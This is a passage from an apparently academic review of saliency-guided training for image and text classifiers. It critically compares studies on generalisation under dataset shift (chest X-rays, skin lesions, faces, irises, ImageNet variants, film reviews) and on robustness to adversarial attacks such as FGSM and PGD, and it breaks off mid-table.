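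Outside question answering, Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2024), in *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency*, report that human saliency maps helped networks generalise to new data. Their method, CYBORG, penalises differences between a network's saliency map and a human one. It beat training without human maps on all three tasks they tested, which were detecting artificial faces, fake irises and abnormal chest X-rays. Networks trained without human maps needed 2.4 times as much data to match CYBORG on irises and 6.1 times as much on X-rays, and on faces more data was not enough. Neither comparison separates the effect of the regions people marked from the effect of the extra loss term.

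Maps of random noise would be a fairly weak control for human saliency maps. Human maps are smooth and often mark the same part of each picture, such as the middle of a face, and a network might benefit from these general properties even if the details were wrong. A stricter control would shuffle the human maps within each class, so that each image gets another image's map. This preserves the typical size, shape and position of the marked regions but removes the information about the particular image. No such comparison appears to have been published for the main methods of saliency-guided training.

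## Tests on medical images, photographs and text

Besides disease, a chest X-ray shows traces of the machine, the patient's posture and the hospital's routines, and a model can use any of these traces as a shortcut. Researchers working with natural data cannot check for every such cue, so they mostly measure accuracy on one of two kinds of test set. The first contains images from other sources. The second contains real images chosen so that the correlation between the disease and a known nuisance, such as the hospital, is the reverse of the one in training.

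### X-rays in which the hospital or the view predicts the disease

Viviano and colleagues tested the common assumption that networks which generalise badly are relying on the wrong part of the image, so correcting their saliency maps should go together with better accuracy. They compared ordinary training with five methods that use annotation masks: training on shuffled backgrounds, ActDiff, the adversarial variant of ActDiff, GradMask and the Ross penalty. They used an 18-layer ResNet throughout and averaged each result over ten random seeds.

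The researchers began with an artificial task in which a network classifies images by whether they contain one or two randomly placed crosses. In the 500 training images, a small box sits in the lower left corner if there is one cross and in the lower right corner if there are two. In the validation and test images, the corners are swapped. They measured performance by AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a network gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, guessing has 0.5, and a fully reversed ranking has 0.

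Ordinary training quickly reached an AUC of 0 on the validation images, so the network had learned the box. Shuffled backgrounds, ActDiff and the adversarial variant all solved the task, though the adversarial variant converged with more difficulty. GradMask and the Ross penalty stopped the network from relying on the box, but training was unstable and never reached the best accuracy. Across individual runs, networks whose maps overlapped more with the crosses tended to have a higher AUC. The networks trained on shuffled backgrounds were an exception, since their maps still marked the box.

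The first X-ray task was to recognise an enlarged heart. The images came from two collections, PadChest and one from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In the 5,542 training images, 90% of the sick patients came from PadChest and 90% of the healthy ones from NIH. In the 2,770 test images, the two sources were swapped. A network that relied only on the source of an image would have a test AUC of 0.10, because it would rank 1% of the pairs of sick and healthy patients correctly and tie on 18%, and ties count half. The annotation mask was the circle described earlier, which leaves out the edges of the image.

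The second task was to recognise pneumonia. The nuisance was the view, meaning whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. Again, 90% of the sick patients had one view in training and the other in the test. The masks were boxes around the affected parts of the lungs. There were 2,696 training images and 1,348 test images.

For both tasks, Viviano and colleagues also built versions of the data in which the hospital or view had no link with the disease. The table gives the AUC with and without the link. For networks trained with the link, the overlap columns give the intersection over union between the mask and the highest-scoring pixels of the gradient map.

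| Training | Hospital link: AUC | Overlap | No hospital link: AUC | View link: AUC | Overlap | No view link: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Shuffled backgrounds | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial variant | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
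| Ross penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.75 |

With the hospital link, shuffling the backgrounds was the simplest method and had the highest average AUC. It raised the AUC from 0.70 to 0.77, although the maps overlapped slightly less with the mask than after ordinary training. ActDiff and GradMask improved the maps a lot and the AUC a little. None of the AUC gains is large compared with the variation between runs; the standard error of the 0.07 gain is about 0.03. Every method stayed far below the 0.93 that ordinary training reached without the link. The Ross penalty made the results worse, possibly because the search for its weight did not go high enough.

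The view was a much stronger cue. Ordinary training scored 0.20, not far above the 0.10 of a network that uses only the view. GradMask raised the score to 0.49, which is still no better than guessing, even though its maps overlapped with the lesions more than any other method's. ActDiff scored highest, at 0.68, while the overlap of its maps with the lesions fell from 0.10 to 0.08. The overlap also fell for two other kinds of map, from 0.05 to 0.02 for integrated gradients and from 0.08 to 0.04 for occlusion.

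ActDiff's 0.68 is also higher than its 0.60 without the link, which is hard to explain if the network had learned to use only the lungs. The validation images had the same reversed link as the test images, so choosing settings on them may have favoured networks that benefited from the reversal.

Several methods lowered the AUC when there was no link to remove. For enlarged hearts, ActDiff lowered it from 0.93 to 0.63, with results that varied widely between runs. For pneumonia, ActDiff lowered it by 0.16 and its adversarial variant by 0.11, while a network trained with shuffled backgrounds did no better than chance. This last result may be because only the images with pneumonia have boxes, so the network could learn to detect an unshuffled patch, which is useless in the test, where no image is shuffled. GradMask and the Ross penalty changed the AUC by at most 0.01.

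### What follows from the mismatch

Viviano and colleagues concluded that saliency and generalisation are only tenuously related in real data. Overlap correlated with AUC in the counting task but not in either X-ray task, and they came to doubt that saliency maps can show whether a model has overfitted. They suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always be confined to one part of the image. A change of view alters the lungs, shoulders and torso together, so no mask can separate its effects from those of the disease. A convolutional network also applies the same filters across the whole image, so a filter learned inside the mask may respond to similar patterns outside it.

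They acknowledge that the samples were small, the shifts were large and all the real images were medical, and that a network could still use misleading cues inside the mask. They add that methods for guiding saliency without masks might show a closer relationship between the maps and accuracy.

Overlap with a mask measures only a map's plausibility. The X-ray study has no test of faithfulness, so a map may miss a lesion that the network uses. Chance overlap also depends on the size of the mask. If the mask covers a fraction $f$ of the image, a random ranking of the pixels scores about $f/(2-f)$, which is 0.33 for half the image and 0.05 for a tenth. Overlaps near 0.1 therefore make it hard to tell a slightly better map from a slightly worse one. The X-ray results are good evidence against using overlap with a mask as a substitute for a test on shifted data, but weaker evidence that the networks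 ignored the lesions.

### Skin lesions and COVID X-rays

Rieger and colleagues reported that CDEP succeeded on the skin photographs, in which coloured patches appear only with benign lesions. Of the 21,654 photographs, 2,282 show cancers. The researchers trained only the last layers of a 16-layer network pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives averages over three runs. F1 combines the share of flagged lesions that are cancers with the share of cancers that the network flags.

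| Training | AUC, no patches in test | F1, no patches in test | AUC, all test images | F1, all test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, without the patched training images | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Ross penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |

CDEP did best in every column, but the second row is the more useful comparison, because anyone who can find the patches well enough to penalise them can also leave those photographs out. Leaving them out gave about half of CDEP's gain on test images without patches. CDEP's remaining advantage is 0.01 in AUC and 0.02 in F1, which may come from the benign photographs it keeps, since a lesion beside a patch can still be a useful example.

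The test also misses the more dangerous error, in which a network might call a cancer benign because there is a patch next to it. The collection has no photographs of cancers with patches, and the test set excludes all patched photographs, so the results show only how well each network classifies lesions when the patch is absent. Pasting patches onto the photographs of cancers would have measured the danger directly.

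Li, Qiang and colleagues (2022) used a more realistic change of data to test the method that combines the SGT procedure with adversarial attacks. In *Saliency Guided Adversarial Training for Learning Generalizable Features*, they trained an 18-layer ResNet to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In each image, they masked the 10% of pixels with the lowest gradients before adding the adversarial perturbation. They sorted the gradients by signed value so that the masked pixels would include those with strongly negative gradients, which they argue count against the class and may belong to the background.

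One study used 6,334 X-rays from one collection for training, validation and an internal test. The external test combined COVID-19 X-rays from publicly available figures and websites with X-rays of healthy patients from a single US hospital. With ordinary training, the AUC fell from 0.82 on the internal test to 0.75 on the external test, while with the combined method it rose from 0.80 to 0.82.

Most of the external gain came from the adversarial part of the training. Without masking, the model scored 0.81 on the external test. Masking 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of the pixels gave 0.78, 0.82, 0.79 and 0.80, so three of the four amounts did worse than no masking. Masking did help on the internal test, where it raised the AUC from 0.76 to at least 0.80. Li and colleagues report no repeated runs, and differences of 0.01 or 0.02 could easily be due to chance.

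They also acknowledge that their external test is easier than the internal one, because its negative cases are healthy, while some negative patients in the internal test may have other lung diseases. The sick and healthy patients in the external test also come from different sources, so a network could do well by recognising the source, as in the X-ray task with the hospital link. However, it could not have learned from the training data which source to favour.

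### Human marks on faces, irises and chests

In *CYBORG* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2021), people did the task themselves and marked what they relied on, whereas the masks in the X-ray and skin studies show where the disease or a nuisance is. The researchers showed 363 people pairs of faces, one real and one artificial, and asked them to tell the two apart and highlight the regions that supported their decision. Participants were right 69.2% of the time, while those in an earlier study who did the same task without highlighting did no better than chance. The researchers kept only the marks from correct decisions, which left 1,821 training images.

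The network's own map is a class activation map, a forerunner of Grad-CAM. It is a weighted sum of the last feature maps $f_n$, and the weights are those that the final layer already uses for the predicted class $c$:

$$s^{\text{model}} = \sum_n w_n^{(c)} f_n, \qquad L = (1-\alpha)\, d\left(s^{\text{human}}, s^{\text{model}}\right) + \alpha\, L_{\text{task}}$$

The function $d$ measures the distance between the human map and the network's map after both are scaled to between 0 and 1. Computing the network's map requires no gradient, so a training step requires no second derivatives. The 2021 experiments used the squared distance for $d$ and set $\alpha$ to 0.5.

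The test had 100,000 real faces and 600,000 artificial ones from six generators. About half of the artificial training faces came from one of these generators, StyleGAN2, although Boyd and colleagues describe all six as absent from training. Over ten runs of a DenseNet, a standard convolutional network, the human maps raised the AUC on StyleGAN2 faces from 0.529 to 0.704. On StarGANv2, which transfers the style of one face to another, the AUC rose from 0.403 to 0.513, which is still close to chance. Ordinary training on seven times as many images raised the AUC on StyleGAN2 slightly more, to 0.716, but did worse than the human maps overall. The advantage of the human maps therefore lay mainly in the other five generators.

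Boyd and colleagues tested the method again in 2024, adding the iris and chest X-ray tasks. University staff and students marked the irises, and the chest maps recorded where five radiologists looked while writing their normal reports. The study also added comparisons that replaced the human maps with random noise, inverted human maps, a blob in the centre of every image, or automatic outlines of the face, iris or chest. The table gives the average AUC over ten runs.

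| Guidance | Faces, DenseNet | Faces, ResNet | Faces, Inception | Irises, DenseNet | Chests, DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.528 | 0.526 | 0.555 | 0.881 | 0.734 |
| Random noise | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.675 | 0.889 | 0.699 |
| Inverted human maps | 0.460 | 0.554 | 0.662 | 0.823 | 0.444 |
| Central blob | 0.754 | 0.695 | 0.738 | 0.848 | 0.726 |
| Automatic outline | 0.615 | 0.565 | 0.581 | 0.900 | 0.739 |
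| Human maps | 0.714 | 0.669 | 0.704 | 0.929 | 0.762 |

On faces, using the same blob for every picture worked better than using the human maps in all three networks. Boyd and colleagues explain that the faces had already been cropped and aligned, so the centre of the image always contains the features that people tend to mark. This is plausible, but then one line of code could have replaced the 10,750 annotations. For the Inception network, noise produced about 80% of the gain from human maps, and inverted maps produced about 70%. These results do not fit the paper's statement that noise came nowhere near the human maps.

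The evidence for human maps is much stronger on iris and chest images. On both, human maps outperformed every replacement, and inverted maps made performance worse. Noise maps barely helped on iris images and lowered the AUC on chest images, so a general regularising effect cannot explain the gains from human maps. People may mark much the same area in most irises, so the results do not establish that the marks on each individual image mattered. Using the average human map for every image would have tested this.

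Training with human maps also had the advantage of more tuning. For each network and task, Boyd and colleagues used AUC on validation images to choose among five distance measures and 19 values of $\alpha$, whereas ordinary training had nothing comparable to tune. With a single setting for all networks and tasks, the DenseNet's AUC was 0.619 on faces, 0.911 on irises and 0.756 on chests. It kept most of the gain on irises and chests, but only about half of the gain on faces.

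For irises, the researchers also compared the loss on the saliency map with a form of rationale-based augmentation from their earlier work, which blurs the parts of each training image that people did not mark. Blurring gave AUCs between 0.883 and 0.891 for the three networks, while the single setting of CYBORG gave AUCs between 0.905 and 0.916. This is one of the few direct comparisons in which a loss on the map did better than altering the images. It is hard to know how general the result is, because blurring is only one way to alter images, and it leaves large shapes visible and makes the training images less sharp than the test images.

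### Photographs and vision transformers

Large pretrained networks are too expensive for most researchers to train again from the start. Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, therefore adjusted finished vision transformers in a short round of fine-tuning. They used three photographs from each of 500 ImageNet classes, 1,500 in all, with outlines of the objects. Their map $R$ combines the transformer's attention weights with gradients, and the loss has three parts:

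$$L = 0.8\left[ 2\, \| R \odot (1 - S) \|^2 + 0.3\, \| S \odot (R - 1) \|^2 \right] + 0.2\, H\left(\hat{c}, f(x)\right)$$

Up to scaling, the first term pushes saliency outside the outline $S$ towards 0, and the second pushes saliency inside it towards 1. The second has a small weight because a network should be able to use some parts of an object more than others. The last term is the cross-entropy between the network's output $f(x)$ and its own top prediction $\hat{c}$, which makes the network more confident in what it already predicts. Without such a term, the maps came to look like the outlines, but accuracy collapsed.

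Chefer and colleagues tested seven transformers on photographs and drawings from outside ImageNet. The averages over the seven were as follows.

| Test data | Change with human outlines | Change with automatic outlines |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation images | −0.8 points | −0.5 points |
| ImageNet-A, photographs that standard models get wrong | +5.8 | +6.1 |
| ObjectNet, objects in unusual positions and places | +5.0 | +5.0 |
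| ImageNet-R, art and other renditions | +2.7 | +2.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +0.9 | +1.1 |

The gains are smallest for sketches and art, which often have a plain background or none, and this fits the idea that the fine-tuned networks rely less on backgrounds. People don't have to draw the object outlines, since outlines from a method that finds objects without labels worked just as well. The researchers chose the learning rate by its effect on ordinary ImageNet images, so a developer without shifted data could follow the same procedure.

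GradMask and the Ross penalty, adapted to the same fine-tuning, helped less than the new method. For a medium-sized transformer called ViT-B, accuracy on ImageNet-A was 16.0% before fine-tuning, 17.5% with GradMask, 18.9% with the Ross penalty and 24.1% with the new method. Chefer and colleagues had trouble finding settings for the two older methods that satisfied both terms of the loss, and think plain gradients are less stable in transformers. The older methods' losses also used the correct labels, while the new one used the network's own predictions, so the gap does not come from the choice of map alone.

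*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, March 2026) replaced the outline of the whole object with its parts. A language model proposed features for each class, such as "long beak" for a bird, and a second model found them in the photographs. Features may also lie outside the object, such as water around a duck. The training set again had 1,500 photographs, and the main results are averages over five choices of classes.

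Fine-tuning ViT-B with part masks raised its accuracy on ImageNet-A from 16.1% to 26.1%, while fine-tuning with object outlines raised it to 24.1%. On ordinary ImageNet images, part masks raised accuracy by 1.0 point and outlines lowered it by 1.3. Allowing the network to use helpful context may therefore avoid some of the usual accuracy loss on ordinary images. Averaged over four networks, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by 7.3 points for the classes used in fine-tuning and by 8.0 for the others, so the networks had not just memorised something about the training classes.

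Some of the study's figures are hard to reconcile. After fine-tuning, ViT-B's accuracy on ObjectNet is 42.3% in the comparison with outlines but 54.3% in the main results. Four quite different networks in the main results all score between 27.7% and 27.9% on ImageNet-A, although their accuracy on ordinary images differs by up to six percentage points. The effect is in the same direction as in Chefer and colleagues' study, but its size is uncertain.

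Elisha and colleagues also removed terms from the loss one at a time. In this experiment, ViT-B scored 24.1% on ImageNet-A with the full loss, 19.1% without the penalty on saliency outside the parts, and 18.0% without the confidence term, which uses the network's own predictions. Using the correct labels instead of those predictions gave 21.4%. Removing the reward for saliency on the parts did not change the score. The gain therefore needs both the background penalty and the confidence term. The experiments did not include fine-tuning with random masks or with the confidence term alone, either of which would show how much of the gain depends on the regions that the masks mark.

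One of the study's baselines, RRDA by Santos and Zanchettin, comes close to testing whether the loss on the map is necessary, because it uses explanations without that loss. It uses them to decide how to alter the training images while keeping the object in the foreground. The table gives ViT-B's accuracy on SI-Score, a set of artificial images in which the object's position, rotation and size vary.

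| Method | Position | Rotation | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 34.3% | 40.3% | 55.3% |
| RRDA | 38.5% | 50.7% | 62.7% |
| Chefer and colleagues' method, human outlines | 39.0% | 51.7% | 62.5% |
| Part masks | 39.2% | 52.2% | 63.2% |

Altering the images gave about nine tenths of the largest gain in each column. This agrees with Dembinsky and colleagues' results on planted shortcuts, where training on altered images also produced most of the gain.

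### How the image studies compare

The studies differ in ways that affect how much a reported gain is worth.

| Data | Shift in the test | Can a mask isolate the cue? | Baseline that changes only the training images | Runs per result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, hospital link | yes, the link reverses | partly | shuffled backgrounds, highest average | 10 |
| X-rays, view link | yes, the link reverses | no | shuffled backgrounds, near guessing | 10 |
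| Skin lesions | mild, no patches in the test | mostly | leaving out patched images, almost as good | 3 |
| COVID X-rays | yes, but an easier test | partly | none | not reported |
| Faces | yes, mostly new generators | unknown | none | 10 |
| Irises | yes, a separate benchmark | unknown | blurring, worse | 10 |
| Chest X-rays with eye tracking | no | unknown | none | 10 |
| Photographs, object outlines | yes, several new collections | partly | none | one choice of classes, more in an appendix |
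| Photographs, part masks | yes, several new collections | partly | RRDA, almost as good | 5 |

Baselines that only change the training images usually come close to or beat methods with a loss on the saliency map. The iris images are the clearest exception. On the X-rays whose view was linked to the label, the shuffling baseline failed and ActDiff worked, but it has no loss on the saliency map either.

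Viviano and colleagues chose their settings using images in which the link was already reversed. CYBORG's validation faces came from the same sources as its training faces, and Chefer and colleagues tuned on ordinary photographs. The gains on new data in these last two studies are therefore more relevant to practice than gains of the same size from a study that tuned on shifted images.

### Text

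A mask is easier to define for text than for images, because the cue is often a word. Rieger and colleagues planted words in film reviews and trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word, to tell positive reviews from negative ones. In one version, every positive training review contained "text" and every negative one contained "video". Penalizing those words with CDEP raised accuracy on unbiased reviews from 56.6% to 75.4%. When the planted words were "the" and "a", accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.2%. A third version used "he" and "she", which appeared in only about 2% of the training reviews. On test sentences that contained one of these pronouns, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 78.0%.

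The gains are large, but the researchers did not compare CDEP with deleting the planted words or report the accuracy of a network trained without them. A penalty is more useful than deletion if a word such as "the" sometimes carries meaning that the network should use.

Human rationales mark the words that support the correct label, rather than identifying a shortcut. *ER-Test* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) examined explanation regularisation, the usual name in language research for an attribution constraint that pulls a model's word scores towards such rationales. The study used BERT-style models, which assign a text to a class, on two classification tasks with six datasets. The word scores came from gradients multiplied by the input, from attention weights, or from a second model trained to produce them.

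Most earlier work had tested such models on new examples from the training dataset, with mixed results. Joshi and colleagues added three kinds of test outside it:

- Other datasets for the same task.
- Contrast sets, in which people make small edits that change the meaning of real examples, such as turning "big dog" into "small dog". A model gets credit only if it classifies the original and all its edited versions correctly.
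- Functional tests, which use sentences built from templates to check a single ability, such as handling negation or typing errors.

Explanation regularisation had little effect on accuracy within the training dataset but could produce large gains outside it. This would be expected if ordinary training relies on cues particular to one dataset. It also explains how earlier studies could reach different conclusions about whether rationales help, since they mostly tested within the training dataset, where there was little to gain.

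The comparison covered six ways to measure the distance between a model's scores and a rationale. Most of them push the scores of marked words up and those of unmarked words down. The order loss asks only that every marked word score higher than every unmarked one:

$$\Phi = \sum_{t\, \in\, \text{marked}} \left( \min\left( \frac{r_t}{\max_{j\, \in\, \text{unmarked}} r_j} - 1,\; 0 \right) \right)^2$$

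If the highest score of an unmarked word is 0.5, a marked word with a score of 0.7 adds nothing and one with 0.4 adds 0.04. When annotators mark too many words, this measure does less harm because the extra words do not need scores close to 1. The best measure depended on the task.

Joshi and colleagues also obtained gains outside the training dataset with annotations that took less work to produce, either rationales made automatically from one list of words for the whole task or human rationales for only some of the training examples. For the same amount of annotators' time, marking rationales improved accuracy on new data more than labelling additional examples did.

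The settings were tuned on examples from the training dataset, so the gains did not depend on access to shifted data. However, the six measures had so little effect on accuracy within that dataset that accuracy there is little help to a developer choosing between them.

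## Tests under adversarial attack

The simplest common adversarial attack on images, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), makes in one step the change that does the most damage when the loss is linear:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, computes a new gradient after each one, and keeps every pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value. Because it can follow a curved loss, it usually lowers accuracy more than FGSM at the same $\epsilon$. A white-box attack uses the gradients of the network under attack, while a transferred attack uses images made with a different network. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, so an $\epsilon$ of 0.25 is a quarter of the full range and 8/255 is eight grey levels.

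### Defences that mislead the attack

FGSM and PGD both follow the gradient, so a network with obfuscated gradients can withstand them and still be vulnerable. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of distillation, a defence that trains a network to match the probabilities of an earlier one. Distillation divides the logits by a constant, 50 in this experiment, during training but not at test time. A gap of 3 between the divided logits therefore becomes 150 at test time, so the probability of the predicted class rounds to 1 and the gradient of the loss rounds to 0.

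On handwritten digits, FGSM then usually returned the original image unchanged, so the network looked robust. But two other attacks fooled it at least as often as they fooled an undefended network. One used adversarial images made with other networks. The other was a version of FGSM that aims for a chosen wrong class, which worked because the loss for a wrong class still has a large gradient.

*Saliency Diversified Deep Ensemble for Robustness to Adversaries* (Bogun, Kostadinov and Borth, 2022) trained three networks together and penalised similarity between their saliency maps, so that one change to an image would be less likely to fool all three. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a 10-step PGD attack at strength 0.3 reduced accuracy to 2.9% for an ordinary trio and 21.4% for the trio trained with the penalty.

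However, the guided trio kept 70.7% accuracy on FGSM images made from the trio itself, but only 38.6% on FGSM images made with a separately trained copy. An attacker with full access could also have used the copy's images, so a good white-box attack should lower accuracy at least as much as a transferred one. The opposite result suggests that the guided networks' own gradients are unreliable for finding their weaknesses, and the 21.4% may be too high for the same reason. On CIFAR-10, the guided trio kept only 2.3% accuracy under PGD, although an $\epsilon$ of 0.3 is a very large change for such images.

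AutoAttack is a common test that combines four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. Misleading gradients are therefore unlikely to inflate its results, as Redgrave and Czajka (2025) note in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*. An adaptive attack, which the tester designs for one defence, can be stricter.

### Two opposite results for the SGT procedure

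Two studies tested SGT under attack and reached opposite conclusions. Karkehabadi (2023), in *Does Saliency-Based Training Bring Robustness for Deep Neural Networks in Image Classification?*, found that SGT made networks less robust than ordinary training did. Guesmi, Aswani and Shafique (2024), in *Exploring the Interplay of Interpretability and Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, found that it made them more robust. Both used white-box attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but their training differed in almost every other respect.

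| | Karkehabadi | Guesmi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network for MNIST | two convolutional layers | AlexNet, a larger convolutional network |
| Network for CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, pretrained on ImageNet | ResNet18 |
| Optimiser | Adadelta, learning rate 0.1 | SGD, learning rate 0.01 for MNIST and 0.0001 for CIFAR-10 |
| Epochs | 100 | 20 for MNIST, 100 for CIFAR-10 |
| Features masked | 50% | 30% or 50% for MNIST, 10% or 20% for CIFAR-10 |
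| Attacks | FGSM, PGD, and PGD without a random start | FGSM, PGD, and an iterated attack with momentum |
| Accuracy under attack with SGT | lower | higher |

Karkehabadi reports accuracy under attack only as curves. On unaltered images, SGT lowered accuracy from 99.3% to 98.8% on MNIST and from 82.8% to 82.2% on CIFAR-10.

Guesmi and colleagues report that SGT gives large gains in accuracy under attack. On MNIST under FGSM at 0.25, accuracy was 27.9% with ordinary training, 51.8% with SGT at 30% masking, and 44.3% with SGT at 50% masking. Under PGD at 0.2, it was 16.4% with ordinary training and 49.1% with SGT. On CIFAR-10 under FGSM at 0.025, SGT raised accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

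The amount of masking cannot explain the disagreement on MNIST, because SGT with 50% masking helped in one study and hurt in the other. It could matter on CIFAR-10, where Karkehabadi masked much more.

The length of training is a more promising explanation. Ross and Doshi-Velez observed that accuracy under attack tends to fall as training continues. SGT adds a second term to the loss, which may slow the fit to the training data. SGT might then do better after 20 epochs for the same reason that early stopping would, and the advantage might disappear by 100 epochs. On CIFAR-10, Guesmi and colleagues also trained for 100 epochs, but with a very low learning rate. Redgrave and Czajka used the same kind of network and optimiser but started at a rate 100 times higher. Neither SGT study tests this explanation, which would require comparing networks that fit the training data equally well.

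Karkehabadi suggests that robustness also falls because SGT concentrates large gradients on the main object, which directs the attack there. This is doubtful for FGSM, which moves every pixel by the same amount whatever the size of its gradient. To a first approximation, the damage depends on the sum of the gradients' absolute values. In the two-weight model, changing the weights from $(1.5, 1.5)$ to $(3, 0)$ concentrates the gradient on one feature but leaves the sum at 3. SGT makes a network more robust if the gradients it shrinks lose more in total than the others gain, and less robust if they lose less. Its loss does not directly control this balance, so either result is possible.

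Guesmi and colleagues also compared SGT with adversarial training and with two methods that combine them. The method of Li and colleagues, from the COVID experiments, masks features and then attacks the image. ASGT, the method from Guesmi's group, attacks the image first and then masks the features with the lowest gradients. These are the results under PGD at 0.2 on MNIST.

| Training | Accuracy |
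|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.4% |
| Adversarial training with FGSM | 8.3% |
| SGT | 49.1% |
| Li and colleagues' combination | 49.0% |
| ASGT | 55.7% |

In the second row, adversarial training did worse than no defence, and slightly worse than guessing among ten digits. This is probably because the network trained only on one-step attacks. A network can learn to resist these by shaping its loss so that a single gradient is misleading, which does not help against attacks with several steps. The result is therefore weak evidence of how SGT compares with competent adversarial training. Guesmi and colleagues also do not state how many steps the PGD attack took, so the result does not show whether the attack was strong enough to test SGT properly.

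A decisive experiment would train the two networks used by Guesmi and colleagues and the two used by Karkehabadi, each with and without SGT, from several random starts until accuracy settles. It would then test them against AutoAttack, PGD with many steps and restarts, and an adaptive attack. It would also need a control that masks the same share of pixels at random. Neither study used AutoAttack or random masking, and it is unclear whether anyone else has tested SGT in this way.

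There is indirect evidence that the random control matters. In *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (Mangla, Singh and Balasubramanian, 2020), adding uniform noise of up to 8/255 to CIFAR-10 training images, without using saliency maps, raised accuracy under 5-step PGD at 1/255 from 47.7% to 61.2%. SGT disturbs images much more, replacing up to half of the pixels with random values, so it could improve robustness even if the choice of pixels were irrelevant.

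SGDrop, unlike SGT, removes the most salient features during training. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* on eight photo datasets under 10-step PGD at 0.02. SGDrop was more robust than ordinary training on four datasets and less robust on the other four.

### Penalising the size of the gradient

Double backpropagation has a clearer theoretical link to robustness than SGT because it directly penalises the size of the loss gradient with respect to the input. Ross and Doshi-Velez tested it on MNIST, photographs of house numbers, and letters in many fonts. They chose the penalty strength that gave the best accuracy under transferred FGSM attacks, considering only strengths at which the network kept at least 97% of its accuracy on ordinary images.

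The penalised networks withstood attacks transferred from other networks well. Adversarial training with FGSM at 0.3 was sometimes slightly better against attacks up to that strength, but the penalty was generally better against stronger ones. However, the penalised networks seemed vulnerable to white-box attacks, and images that fooled them also fooled every other network. On the house-number images, combining the penalty with adversarial training gave the best results against white-box attacks. A training update took slightly more than twice as long as usual with the penalty and about three times as long with adversarial training.

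Chen and colleagues later tested a gradient penalty with white-box PGD. Accuracy under attack averaged 20.1% across eight datasets, compared with 13.1% for ordinary training. Most of the gain came from two datasets, and accuracy fell on three others. On one dataset of wildlife photographs, accuracy without an attack also fell from 79.1% to 45.6%. The choice of network may partly explain these weak results. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced ReLU units with smooth ones and reached 52% accuracy under attack on ImageNet with a gradient penalty, close to the 56% they report for adversarial training.

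Ross and Doshi-Velez also ran an experiment with 11 people to test whether the penalised networks made more understandable mistakes. They altered images of digits and house numbers until a network assigned each one to a chosen wrong class. Participants saw 30 of these images without the original labels and named the two most plausible answers for each. In the table, "fooled" is the share of images for which a person's first choice was the chosen wrong class. "Reasonable" is the share for which the person either named that class or found the image unrecognisable.

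| Network | MNIST, fooled | MNIST, reasonable | House numbers, fooled | House numbers, reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.0% | 26.0% | 40.0% | 63.3% |
| Distillation | 0.0% | 23.5% | 1.7% | 25.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 16.4% | 41.8% | 46.3% | 81.5% |

The attack more often had to produce an image that looked like the target digit in order to fool a penalised network. Participants described many of these images as fairly convincing, whereas the other two networks seemed to be fooled by meaningless noise.

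The evidence is weak, however. The differences in unreasonable mistakes between the penalised and ordinary networks had p-values of 0.07 and 0.08. The "reasonable" figures also count images that the attack had ruined. The experiment did not include an adversarially trained network, so it cannot show whether the penalty makes mistakes more understandable than adversarial training, the usual defence, does.

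### Training the gradient to point towards a class

In an adversarially trained network, changing an image along the gradient for "horse" gradually gives it the features of a horse, while in an ordinary network it mostly adds grain. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same property in networks made robust by randomised smoothing. Robustness therefore seems to produce such gradients whether it comes from adversarial training or from smoothing.

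Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the opposite direction. They trained networks to have these gradients without showing them any attacked images, using the loss

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{c} \left[ 1 - \cos\left( \nabla_x f_c(x),\, g(x, c) \right) \right]$$

where $f_c$ is the score of class $c$ and $g(x, c)$ is a target direction. The cosine ignores length, so the loss does not penalise large gradients as double backpropagation does.

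They tried several sources for the target. The simplest is the difference $r_c - x$ between the training image $x$ and a representative $r_c$ of the class, which can be an arbitrary image from the class, the class average, or the image in the class most similar to $x$. A more elaborate target comes from a diffusion model, which learns to generate images by removing noise. The model predicts how to change a noisy image with and without being given the class, and the difference between the two predictions is the direction that makes the image look more like that class.

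The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet18. The last two columns show accuracy under AutoAttack, first when the total change to the image is limited to a Euclidean length of 0.5, then when the change to each pixel is limited to 8/255.

| Training | No attack | Length 0.5 | 8/255 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Target: one image per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
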